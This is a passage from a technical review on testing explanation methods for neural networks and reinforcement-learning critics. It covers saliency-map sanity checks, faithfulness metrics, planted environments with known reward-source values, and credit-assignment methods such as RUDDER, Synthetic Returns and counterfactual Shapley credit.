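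With integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible in the maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by size of effect, ignoring sign, stayed similar. But when the ranking included the sign, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. In a value attribution, the sign distinguishes treats from hazards, so a method that does respond to the critic could fail a comparison that ignores the sign.

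### Replies to the randomization tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task can make a good method fail a sanity check. In a standard image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. The maps would then be similar even if the method depended on the network.

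The tasks were designed so that the correct map should differ from an untrained network's. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each image showed two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those for untrained networks. The evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it undermines the general claim that Guided BackProp ignores the model. Since both methods passed, the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

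The same problem would affect a planted environment with one coin on a blank floor. Placing a decoy beside the coin fixes it. An untrained critic provides no basis for attributing more value to one object than the other, while a trained critic should depend on the coin alone.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify two further problems. Random noise scores very well, because the test rewards low similarity between two maps and two noise maps have almost nothing in common. Randomizing the top layers also leaves the lower layers intact, so anything the lower layers filter out still can't affect the output. In a network with skip connections, the outputs before and after randomizing one layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should also have stayed similar.

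Binder and colleagues found that Guided BackProp and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance back from the output one layer at a time, did worse than the gradient methods on the randomization test. But these methods did much better on a test that blurs the highlighted regions and measures the effect on the network's output. Several members of the team had helped develop LRP, so they had an interest in the result, but the argument about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on it. They accept that a good method should respond to the model's weights, but object to ranking methods by the size of the response.

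Random amounts would pass a planted test that only checked whether the amounts changed when the critic changed. Scoring the new amounts as well avoids this problem, because random amounts would be wrong both before and after the change.

### Debugging tests

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults and checked whether explanations revealed them. They trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background.

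The study compared maps from 15 methods with a reference map of the correct answer, using SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, while random maps scored close to zero. However, the reference took its weights from each method's own map of the background without the animal. Against a second reference, which assigned all the relevance to the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored only 0.06 and 0.08. Those two had scored highest against the first reference. A designer should therefore compute the reference for a value attribution without using the method under test.

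The methods were less successful with other faults. When Adebayo and colleagues mislabeled 10% of the training images, the maps for those images closely resembled the maps from a network trained on correct labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Guided BackProp and several related methods were again insensitive to randomizing the upper layers of a network. In a study, 54 participants mostly used the model's predictions, rather than the maps, to decide whether a model was defective.

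*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) points out that the background test assumes the tester already knows which shortcut to look for, and that finding an unknown one is harder. In a planted environment with a distinctive floor under every coin, the designer should test whether a method picks out the floor from a list of everything on the map, instead of testing how much value it attributes to the floor.

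### Randomization tests on reinforcement learning agents

Huber and colleagues ran the parameter test on Q-networks trained on four Atari games, with 1,000 states per game. They tested five perturbation methods, and most produced clearly different maps after randomization. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, the blurring method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Its maps depended little on the output layer's weights, even though those weights directly determine the Q-values.

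To find the cause, they changed one part of the method at a time. Covering regions in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Measuring the change only for the chosen action, rather than for all actions combined, greatly increased the dependence on the output layer. Someone attributing the Q-value of the long route should therefore measure that output alone.

They also included random maps as a control in a separate test, which starts with a fully obscured screen, uncovers the pixels that a map ranks highest, and tracks how quickly the network's output recovers. One version filled the obscured areas with random pixels and measured the chosen action's advantage, which is how much its value exceeds the state's overall value. In this version, random maps beat every method in two games, scoring 0.40 against the best method's 0.38 in Frostbite and 0.89 against 0.87 in Space Invaders.

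These margins are tiny compared with the variation between states, so the safest reading is that no method did better than chance there. The best scores rose to 0.73 and 1.04 with a different way of covering the screen. But the retuned methods fell to about the level of random maps when the test used black pixels instead of random ones. A single test of this kind could easily give a method a high score because it hides parts of the screen the same way the test does.

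In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) dispute the finding that Guided BackProp acts like an edge detector. Across agents trained on Breakout and Seaquest, they found its maps the most stable and informative of those they tried. The maps also helped them find two programming errors in an agent that was already scoring over 3,000 points. The agent's network estimated state values and advantages in separate branches, and the signals in the value branch looked chaotic. This is evidence that the maps can respond to faults in a critic. But their case rests largely on judging the maps by eye, which is unreliable, as the comparison with an edge detector demonstrated.

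*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed explanations of reinforcement learning agents based on saliency maps and found that many were subjective or impossible to disprove. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), that review found that only 7% of the claims had been verified experimentally.

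Beylier and colleagues add up the saliency within each object and follow the totals through training. They use the same 50 inputs throughout, so any change must come from the network's weights rather than from edges or colours on the screen. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, including versions of Pong with different rewards, and check whether differences in the maps correspond to differences in behaviour. Their measurements show that the rewards affect what the maps highlight, but not whether each object gets the right amount of saliency, because ordinary saliency maps have no known correct answer to check against.

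In the two-route task, the designer can train a second critic with the rewards swapped, so that every coin gives a reward of 10 and every gem gives 4, and show both critics the same screen. The agent still prefers the long route, but the value at S is now 9.0 from the coin plus 3.24 from the gem. A method that estimates source values must therefore change its estimate for the coin from 3.6 to 9.0 and for the gem from 8.1 to 3.24, even though the screen is identical.

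## Scoring an attribution and tracing its errors

Suppose a method divides the long route's 11.7 into 1.2 for the coin and 10.5 for the gem. The amounts add up to the critic's output, and the gem correctly gets more than the coin. But each amount is off by 2.4, for a total error of 4.8, which is worse than the 4.5 from an equal split. Whether the method passes depends on which score is used, so the designer should choose the scores before running the method.

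### What each score measures and misses

Let a_c be the amount a method gives to source c in some state, V_c the reference amount, and V̂ the critic's output. The total *absolute error* is

$$E = \sum_c |a_c - V_c|$$

E is in units of reward, so it's easy to interpret. However, an error of 1 counts the same in a state worth 2 as in a state worth 100, and E doesn't show whether the attribution got the total wrong or divided it incorrectly among the sources.

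The *share error* ignores the total and compares only the division:

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \left|\frac{a_c}{\sum_k |a_k|} - \frac{V_c}{\sum_k |V_k|}\right|$$

When all the amounts are positive, H is the fraction of the credit that would have to move to another source. The method above gives the coin 10% instead of 31%, so H is 0.21. The absolute values in the denominators keep the shares finite when gains and losses nearly cancel. But a method that reported 0.36 and 0.81, a tenth of the correct amounts, would get a perfect score.

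*Rank agreement* is the number of pairs of sources that the method orders correctly, minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't measure how far apart the amounts are. With three sources, a random order is correct one time in six, so a designer needs many states to tell a high average from chance.

*Sign agreement* is the fraction of sources whose amount has the correct sign. In an environment without penalties, any method that reports only positive amounts scores 100%.

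*Decoy credit* is the sum of |a_c| over the decoys, divided by the same sum over all objects. The absolute values keep +2 on one decoy and −2 on another from canceling. A score of zero doesn't show that the real sources got the right amounts, and a high score may reflect an error in the critic rather than in the attribution, if the critic's output depends on the decoy.

The sum check measures the difference between V̂ and the sum of the amounts. The table compares four attributions of the 11.7, with a decoy added to the map.

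| Coin, gem, decoy | Total error | Share error | Coin and gem in order? | Decoy credit | Gap in sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 10.5, 0 | 4.8 | 0.21 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 5.85, 5.85, 0 | 4.5 | 0.19 | tied | 0 | 0 |
| 3.6, 6.1, 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.17 | yes | 17% | 0 |
| 3.08, 6.92, 0 | 1.7 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1.7 |

The first attribution scores worst on both error measures and perfectly on the other three measures. The last attribution is the closest to the truth, even though it is the only one that fails the sum check.

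Passing the sum check is especially weak evidence because many methods are built to satisfy it and, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, pass trivially. The check can still help catch programming errors. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during training. It adds up the contributions of a network's components and checks that they match the output to the last digit the computer stores. It also notes a gap between these contributions and the results of patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's activity and measures the effect. Contributions that add up exactly may therefore still poorly predict what happens when a component changes.

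### Scoring the reasons for a choice

To explain why the agent takes the long route, we need to compare it with the short one. Juozapaitis and colleagues define a reward difference explanation (RDX) as the difference between two actions' values for each source:

$$\Delta_c(s, a_1, a_2) = Q_c(s, a_1) - Q_c(s, a_2)$$

The difference is a reason for the first action if it is positive and against it if it is negative. Suppose the method and the equal split both correctly assign 0 to the coin and 9.0 to the gem on the short route.

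| Long route minus short route | Coin | Gem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +3.6 | −0.9 | +2.7 |
| Method | +1.2 | +1.5 | +2.7 |
| Equal split | +5.85 | −3.15 | +2.7 |

The gem is a reason against taking the long route, but the method's attribution makes it the main reason in favor. The equal split has almost the same total error, but it errs in the other direction, so it gets the main reason and both signs right.

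If a method moves δ from the coin to the gem on the long route, the differences become 3.6 − δ for the coin and −0.9 + δ for the gem. The gem's difference has the wrong sign once δ exceeds 0.9, which is less than 8% of the route's value, and the gem appears to be the main reason for choosing the route once δ exceeds 2.25. An attribution that looks fairly accurate for one route can therefore give the wrong reason for choosing it.

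Errors can also cancel when the two routes are compared. A method that reports 1.6 for the coin and 10.1 for the gem on the long route, and −2.0 and 11.0 on the short one, gets all four amounts wrong but both differences between routes right. The designer should therefore score the differences separately from the amounts.

The same arithmetic shows which parts of a published explanation are fragile. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares moving left with moving left while firing in an Atari game. The difference is +0.396 for the reward component linked to a gopher and −0.047 for the one linked to the ground, and the paper concludes that the gopher influenced the decision to move left. A misplaced 0.05 would be enough to turn the ground into a reason for the move. The conclusion about the gopher is safer, because it would take a misplaced 0.22 or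 so to make the ground the main reason.

An RDX with many sources is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced the *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), which consists of two short lists. The first, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive reasons that outweighs all the negative ones together. The second, MSX⁻, shows why every reason in MSX⁺ is necessary. It is the smallest set of negative reasons that outweighs what is left of MSX⁺ after its smallest reason is removed.

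For example, suppose the differences are gold +5, coin +3, gem +2, cliff −6 and monster −1. The negative reasons total 7. Gold alone doesn't outweigh them, but gold and the coin total 8, so these two form MSX⁺. Without the coin, MSX⁺ would total only 5, which the cliff alone outweighs, so MSX⁻ contains only the cliff. The explanation leaves out the gem and the monster.

In the two-route task, the correct MSX⁺ is the coin and the correct MSX⁻ is the gem. The method's version has no negative reasons. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that both lists are empty in this case, meaning the first action is better in every respect. Their formula gives a slightly different result. It requires the positive reasons to total more than the negative ones, and an empty list totals 0, so applied strictly it would put the gem in MSX⁺. The method's answer is wrong under both conventions, but anyone scoring these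 lists has to pick one.

Requiring an exact match between lists is a demanding test, and a small estimation error can make it fail. In the five-source example, overestimating the gold at 7.1 would remove the coin from MSX⁺, while overestimating it at 6.9 would leave MSX⁺ unchanged but add the monster to MSX⁻. It therefore makes sense to report both list matches and the errors in the differences.

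### States, weights and seeds

The choice of test states can make almost any method look good. Suppose a longer version of the route has two states before the coin and eighteen after it, and a method has a total error of 4.8 in each of the first two. In the other eighteen, only the gem lies ahead, so any method that passes the sum check and assigns no value to past rewards has zero error. The average error over all twenty states is then 0.48. Reporting the error separately for states with one, two or three sources still ahead avoids this problem.

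Weighting each state by how often the agent visits it estimates how wrong an explanation would be at a typical moment. But this gives no weight to the short route, which a trained agent never takes, even though computing an RDX requires that route's values. States where the agent has a real choice, such as S, should have a separate average.

For uncertainty intervals, the number of independent results is the number of trained critics, not the number of states. A hundred states scored on one critic share that critic's mistakes. The designer should average over states first, to get one score per critic, and then calculate

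$$\text{mean} \pm t\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of critics, σ is the standard deviation of their scores, and t depends on n. For a 95% interval, t is 2.26 with ten critics and 4.30 with three. If the mean error is 2.0 and σ is 0.6, ten critics give an interval of ±0.43 and three give ±1.49, which is too wide to be much use.

Towers and colleagues repeated each of their training setups three times and plotted the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. This is a reasonable way to summarize how well agents play, but with attributions, the worst quarter may be what a user most needs to know about.

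When comparing two methods, the designer should run both on the same critics and calculate the interval for the difference in error. If one method's error is 0.3 lower on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across ten critics, the interval is 0.3 ± 0.14. The advantage is clear even if the two methods' separate intervals overlap.

### Scores that need no answer key

Most evaluations of explanations in reinforcement learning have no reference decomposition. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) reports that researchers commonly remove the features, states or training data that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance falls substantially. This can show that something matters, but not how much value comes from each source. In the two-route task, replacing the agent's action at S with a random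 one lowers the expected return by 1.35, while doing the same at A or B changes nothing because each has only one move. The test correctly identifies S as the critical state, but doesn't show how much value comes from the coin or the gem.

*XRL-Bench*, by Xiong, Hu and colleagues, offers a standard set of such scores for methods that rank the features of a state. Two of them mask features, for instance by setting them to zero, and measure how often the agent's decision stays the same. Masking important features should change the decision (AIM, lower is better), while masking unimportant ones should not (AUM, higher is better). Two others add a little random noise and measure the change in the network's output, which should be large for important features (PGI) and small for unimportant ones (PGU). A fifth, RIS, measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so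 a method that always gave the same explanation would score perfectly.

In Lunar Lander, the ranking of the seven methods depended on the score. TabularSHAP, which trains a tree-based model to imitate the agent and then explains the imitation, came first on both masking scores and fifth on both noise scores, while TabularLIME's ranks were the reverse. Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average results to the uncertainty that noise introduces, but without a known answer we can't tell which pair of scores was misleading.

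Their way of picking out the important features is also a problem. They tried both the largest values and the largest absolute values, and reported whichever gave the better result. SARFA and PS produce only positive values, so both definitions give them the same features, whereas the methods with negative values effectively got two attempts.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine why such scores disagree. *Infidelity* measures how well the attributed amounts predict changes in the model's output when the input changes:

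$$\text{infidelity} = \text{average of } \left(\varphi \cdot I - \left[f(x) - f(x - I)\right]\right)^2$$

Here f is the model's output, x is the input, I is the change to the input, and φ is the list of attributed amounts. If the change erases one object, φ · I is the amount attributed to that object.

If a perfect critic is trained on maps with different objects missing, under a policy that always takes the better route, erasing either the coin or the long route's gem lowers its estimate at S by 2.7. Deleting either source and retraining gives the same drop. The correct source values, 3.6 and 8.1, therefore have an infidelity of (0.9² + 5.4²)/2 ≈ 15.0. Assigning 2.7 to each source gives an infidelity of 0, the best possible score, even though both values are too low.

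Two other scores apply to explanations that name a set of important features. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the output when those features are removed, and higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the fall when everything else is removed, and lower is better. For the same critic at S, they give:

| Object named as the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 2.7 | 8.1 |
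| Gem on the long route | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Gem on the short route | 0 | 2.7 |

The short route's gem is the worst of the three explanations by comprehensiveness but the best by sufficiency, even though the agent never collects it.

Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these three scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, though they don't conclude that the scores are useless. In their view, the word "faithful" doesn't specify which claim about the model is being tested, which comparisons test it or how to combine the results, so these choices have to depend on the context. A value attribution is already a fairly specific claim. None of the three scores tests it if it is about source values, but infidelity with whole objects erased comes closest if it is about dependence.

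### Checking the scores against known explanations

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four scores on explanations they took to be perfect. They trained decision trees on 50,000 images each to predict a number that depends on how many circles, squares and crosses an image contains. A decision tree checks one pixel at a time, so the pixels on its path to an answer are the ones it used. The team calculated the scores on 2,000 more images.

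| Score | Perfect result | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the scores are too unreliable for real use. They blame much of the problem on altered images that don't look like the training data. Blacking out pixels disrupts an image less on a black background than on a textured one, which is consistent with the drop in three of the four scores. They write that all four got worse, but the Region Perturbation score barely changed.

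The evidence for the broader conclusion is weaker than it seems. The trees show which pixels mattered but not how much, so the team weighted each pixel by a measure of how well it sorted the training data. Infidelity compares this weight with how much the output changes when the pixel is altered, and the two need not match. Region Perturbation averages how far the output falls, so its maximum depends on the original output, and a perfect explanation need not reach 1. Some of the apparent failures may be mismatches between the scores and the answer key.

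In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using a known ranking instead of known amounts. They took an explanation from an established method and made progressively worse versions by replacing more of it with noise each time. A good score should rank the versions from least to most noisy.

Each score was tested on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, by removing the pixels that GradCAM explanations marked as most important. A perfect score would have had a correlation of −1 with the known ranking. The standard fidelity score got 0.81, and ROAR, which retrains the model after removing the pixels, got 0.99, so both ranked the explanations in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Every score recovered the correct order when the important pixels were kept and others were removed.

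The paper's own score, F-Fidelity, is computed after fine-tuning the model on inputs with random parts missing, and scoring never removes more of an input than was missing in that training. F-Fidelity got −0.60 in the CIFAR-100 test, which is the right direction but far from perfect, and −1.00 with another explanation method and on a second set of images. These results support training on incomplete inputs. They don't show that the score can compare different methods, because each ranking contained only degraded copies of one explanation. The ranking is also valid only if the original explanation was good enough for noise to make it worse.

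According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a deliberately wrong attribution called Fake-CAM can outperform leading methods on existing scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that scores can unfairly penalize some methods because their rankings remove different amounts of information from the input, and it adjusts for the expected loss. In a planted environment, the simplest adjustment is to erase the same number of objects for every method.

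Because the designer knows the correct amounts, they can run a stricter version of the noise test. They start with the correct attribution, 3.6 and 8.1, and make four more by moving 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 from the coin to the gem. The score should rank the five from smallest error to largest. A score that fails this test shouldn't be trusted to rank attributions of source values in a game where the correct values are unknown.

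### The comparison nobody seems to have made

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have applied several attribution methods to a trained critic with a single output and scored the results against known source values. The nearest is the CliffWorld test by Juozapaitis and colleagues, but its critics learned a separate value for each source from labelled rewards. The deviations they measured therefore show how well three training rules work, but not whether the sources can be recovered from a critic trained on the total reward.

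XRL-Bench compares several methods on trained agents, but it has no known correct attributions to check them against, and its methods rank input features rather than reward sources. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* divides the value by both reward component and time step. This would provide a detailed reference, but the method learns these amounts from rewards that are already separate.

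*TalkToAgent* comes close in another way. It splits the reward function into components, simulates the agent's future from a given state and action, and adds up the discounted reward from each component, with no retraining. This estimates each source's value from rollouts. The estimates describe the reward the policy will receive, so they would be the same for a half-trained critic as for a perfect one. The agent in the demonstration, which controls water levels in four connected tanks, was trained with SAC. SAC's entropy bonuses would also stop the components from adding up to the critic's output. The system's reported accuracy of 96.7% measures how often it matched a user's question to the right explanation tool, not how accurate the estimates were.

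### Tracing a failure

When an attribution scores badly, the designer should check the reference policy first, then the critic, then the method and finally the scoring, because each check relies on the ones before it. For instance, the designer can't tell whether a critic is wrong without knowing which policy it should evaluate.

The first check on the attribution of 1.2 to the coin and 10.5 to the gem is whether a different policy could explain these values. One could explain the 1.2, since an agent that explored or took the short route more often would get less from the coin. The 10.5 needs another explanation, because no policy starting at S can get more than 9.0 from a gem.

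The designer should check the critic's output next. If it is 10.0 at S instead of 11.7, any attribution that passes the sum check must have a total error of at least 1.7 against the source values, and that 1.7 comes from the critic rather than the attribution method. If the output is correct, the critic may still depend on the objects in unexpected proportions, so the designer should also score the attribution against dependence and provenance. A small error against one of these suggests that the method described the critic accurately but measured that quantity instead of the source values.

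A critic can perform well and still be the source of an attribution's errors. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) plants geometric shapes on complex backgrounds and treats its networks' accuracy of about 99% as evidence that they use the shapes. That inference is reasonable when the backgrounds reveal nothing about the label, but the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on two images was perfectly accurate while ignoring half of the planted objects. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only with handcrafted models, because a trained model may not match those answers.

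The best way to check the method is to run it, with the same settings, on the handwritten critic that adds 3.6 for a coin and 8.1 for a gem. If the result is again 1.2 and 10.5, the error comes from the method. If it is 3.6 and 8.1, the error more likely comes from the trained critic, which needs a closer look. Before concluding that the method is wrong, the designer should also rule out sources the method could not have separated, such as copper and silver.

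To find the faulty part of a method, the designer can change one setting at a time and compare the attributions before and after. Changes in the critic's performance are a poor substitute for this comparison. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes a test that randomized a network's layers, in which accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that two explanations were both faithful.

The last check is to score attributions with known errors. The reference should get a total error of 0. Swapping the coin and the gem should give 9.0, and entering their face values of 4 and 10 should give 2.3. A different result points to mislabelled sources or missing discounting. If the scoring code is correct, the designer should recalculate the averages with other weights. A method that passes when frequent states count for more, but fails when all states count equally, probably makes its errors in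 states the agent rarely visits.

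## Testing credit for steps that earn no reward themselves

Suppose an agent has to pick up a key before it can open a door worth 5 points. The key gives no reward, so its source value is zero and the door accounts for all 5 points. But the agent would have got nothing without the key, so picking it up was a valuable step. A method can therefore be right about which source gave a reward and wrong about which steps earned it, or the reverse.

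The known answer to the first question is the list of source values. For the second, the designer needs the *step credit*, which is how much the return would have fallen if the agent had acted differently at that step. On the long route of the two-route task, the two answers are:

| Move | Discounted reward from this move | Step credit, compared with the short route |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 | 2.7 |
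| A to B | 3.6 (coin) | 0 |
| B to the end | 8.1 (gem) | 0 |

The moves that collect the coin and the gem get no credit because the agent has no alternative at A or B. The source values add up to the full 11.7, while the step credits add up to the 2.7 that the choice at S gained.

### Planted tasks for credit over time

The best-known planted task for testing step credit is Key-to-Door, which Hung and colleagues introduced in 2019. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid version in which the agent spends 15 steps in a room with a key, then 60 steps in a room with apples worth 1 each, and then has 10 steps to open a door worth 5. The door opens only if the agent picked up the key. The apples are a distraction because an algorithm that credits each action with all later reward has to separate the key's effect from variation in how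 many apples the agent collected.

Other tasks test delay alone. In the game Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling balls for 1 point each. Raposo and colleagues withheld the points until the last step of the episode, so an agent that caught seven of 20 balls received a single reward of 7. The designer still knows that each catch contributed 1 point.

Chance can also decide the outcome of a task. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a girl who plays football badly but wins because a new teammate is very good. Standard training would reinforce everything she did. If she instead compares the result with what she should expect with such a strong teammate, the win is no surprise and her own actions get almost no credit. Mesnard and colleagues prove that this comparison is unbiased if the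 extra information it uses doesn't depend on the action receiving credit. The teammate's skill meets this condition, but the final score wouldn't, because her own play affects it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, similarly warns that knowing the outcome isn't enough to tell whether an action caused it or luck did.

### RUDDER, Synthetic Returns and counterfactual contribution analysis

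RUDDER trains a recurrent network to predict an episode's total reward at every step, and credits each step with the change in the prediction. If an agent picks up the key in half of its episodes and always opens the door when it can, the predicted reward from the door rises from 2.5 to 5 when the agent picks up the key. Picking up the key therefore gets a credit of 2.5, and opening the door gets none. But good luck also raises the prediction, and RUDDER then credits whatever action the agent took on that step.

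In one test, *RUDDER* (2018) delays a reward by a known number of steps and measures how long the agent takes to learn, averaged over 100 trials. RUDDER needed about 3,500 episodes with a delay of 10 steps and 3,900 with a delay of 50, while Monte Carlo learning needed about 10,900 and 73,200. This is good evidence that RUDDER's credit reaches distant actions, but learning times don't show whether each step got the right amount. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a uniform rule that gives every step an equal share of the return, and a test of the amounts should include it. In an 85-step episode of Key-to-Door, this rule would give each step about 0.06 points of the door's 5-point reward.

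Synthetic Returns, the method of Raposo and colleagues, predicts each reward from the states the agent visited earlier in the episode:

$$\hat r_t = g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k) + b(s_t)$$

Here c is the learned contribution of a past state, b is the part of the reward that the current state predicts, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether past states matter at this point. The agent then receives c as an extra reward as soon as it enters a state, so it no longer has to wait for the distant reward to learn.

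The simplest test by Raposo and colleagues was a row of 17 states. The agent started in the middle, made ten moves, and got a reward of 1 if it had visited a trigger state seven places to the right. The learned contribution was high at the trigger and close to zero elsewhere. The agent must also pass through the six states on the way, but it visits them in episodes without a reward too, so the method can distinguish them from the trigger. Raposo and colleagues put a random agent's chance of reaching the trigger at 0.8%, which is the chance of moving right seven times in a row. Ten moves leave room for one move to the left, so the true chance is about 2.1%.

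In delayed Catch, the contributions spiked at successful catches and dipped slightly at misses. The agent learned to catch all 20 balls, while the same agent without synthetic returns averaged 13 after more than three times as much training. In Key-to-Door, the contribution spiked when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero for the apples and the door.

Two variants of Key-to-Door are useful because the third room gives no positive reward. In one, opening the door earns no reward and the agent loses 1 point for every step in that room. The key still got a positive contribution, which is correct because opening the door ends the episode and therefore the penalties. In the other, the agent gets −1 for opening the door with a yellow key, −2 with a red key and −5 for not opening it. The agent learned to take the yellow key. The yellow key's correct credit is 4 compared with taking no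 key and 1 compared with taking the red key.

Raposo and colleagues judged recovery from learning curves for four seeds and from plots of the contributions, mostly in a few example episodes. They checked where the spikes fell rather than how high they were, so the tests are better evidence for the timing of the credit than for its size. They also acknowledge that when several states predict the same reward, the method does not determine which one gets the credit. For example, if the key always lay beside the same door frame, either could get the credit.

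Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which Meulemans and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks whether the agent would still have got a reward if it had acted differently. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, give its credit for action a in state s as

$$\frac{P(u \mid s, a)}{P(u \mid s)} - 1$$

where u is a later outcome, usually the reward itself. If the agent picks up the key in half of its episodes, doing so raises the chance of the door's reward from 0.5 to 1, so the result is 1. For the apples it is 0, because the key doesn't affect them.

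This works in Key-to-Door partly because the door's reward is a different size from an apple's. Suppose the door also paid 1 and the agent always collected ten apples. The expected number of rewards of 1 would then be 11 with the key and 10.5 on average, so a version that identifies outcomes by their size would credit the key with 11/10.5 − 1, or about 0.05, for each reward. The key's total credit would be right, but most of it would be linked to apples. A version that identifies outcomes by the object behind each reward would avoid this.

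Meulemans and colleagues planted this kind of dependency in a straight-line version of Key-to-Door. As a stricter test than learning curves, they computed the exact policy gradient, the direction in which training should change the policy, and measured the bias and variance of each method's estimate of it. However, the gradient combines the credits of many steps, so errors in individual credits can cancel out.

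When a method fails, the designer also needs to know whether its definition of credit or its estimate is at fault. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, separated the two for hindsight credit assignment, which measures how much more likely an action looks once we know a later state. The learned estimates did not track the agent's changing policy well. When Schubert replaced them with perfect ones, the agent learned significantly better than the standard method on all his diagnostic tasks.

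### Counterfactual Shapley credit

A reward that needs several actions raises a problem that none of these tests settles. In the example with the key and the door, replacing either action loses all 5 points, so separate comparisons would give out 10 points of credit for a reward of 5. Li and colleagues divide the credit with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory. It replaces the agent's actions one at a time, records how much each replacement lowers the return, and averages over all possible orders:

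$$\varphi_t = \text{average over orders of } \left[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\right]$$

Z is the set of actions replaced before action t, and f(Z) is how much the return falls when every action in Z is replaced. If the key action is replaced first, the return falls by 5 points, and replacing the door action then lowers it no further. In the other order, replacing the door action causes the 5-point fall. Averaging over the two orders gives each action a credit of 2.5. The credits always add up to the difference between the agent's return and the return with every action replaced.

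The replacement actions come from a *comparison policy*, which the designer chooses. Li and colleagues also built a training algorithm, φ-PPO, which gives the agent these credits instead of its rewards. During training, the comparison policy is the agent's own policy.

Their main test is a skill-and-luck task with 100 steps. The first action chooses a branch. On the skill branch, the final action earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. On the luck branch, a coin flip on the second step decides whether the agent wins a prize of about the same discounted value. All other actions are irrelevant. With the right final action, the skill branch is worth about 0.91 after discounting, and the luck branch is worth half that on average.

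Li and colleagues expect a good method to give the final action no credit on the luck branch, and to give the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. The definition can be checked by hand for an agent that acts at random, with its own policy as the comparison. Leaving out the discount, and assuming the coin lands the same way whenever the agent stays on the luck branch, the credits are:

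| Episode | First action | Final action |
|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right final action | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Skill branch, wrong final action | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Luck branch, win | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, loss | −0.25 | 0 |

In the top row, replacing only the first action lowers the average return from 1 to 0.75, because half of the random choices lead to the luck branch, where the return averages 0.5. Replacing only the final action, or both actions, lowers it to 0.5. Replacing the first action therefore lowers the return by 0.25 if it is replaced before the final action and by nothing if it is replaced after, for an average drop of 0.125.

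The final action gets zero credit on the luck branch, as expected. Averaged over the coin, the first action gets 0.125 for choosing the skill branch and 0 for choosing the luck branch. But in a single winning episode, choosing the luck branch gets 0.25, twice as much as choosing the skill branch, so an explanation of one episode could still attribute a lucky win to the agent's choice.

Li and colleagues report that only their method gave the first action more credit on the skill branch, so none of the earlier methods they compared met both expectations. Only their method and the action's advantage over the policy's average gave the final action on the luck branch zero credit. Hindsight credit assignment also failed in training, which they attribute to both branches ending in the same observation. The nonzero credit they report for COCOA on the luck branch is doubtful, because the final action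 there doesn't change the chance of winning and the formula above gives 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0. The paper's appendix also lists COCOA among the methods that give irrelevant actions no credit.

### Results with and without noise

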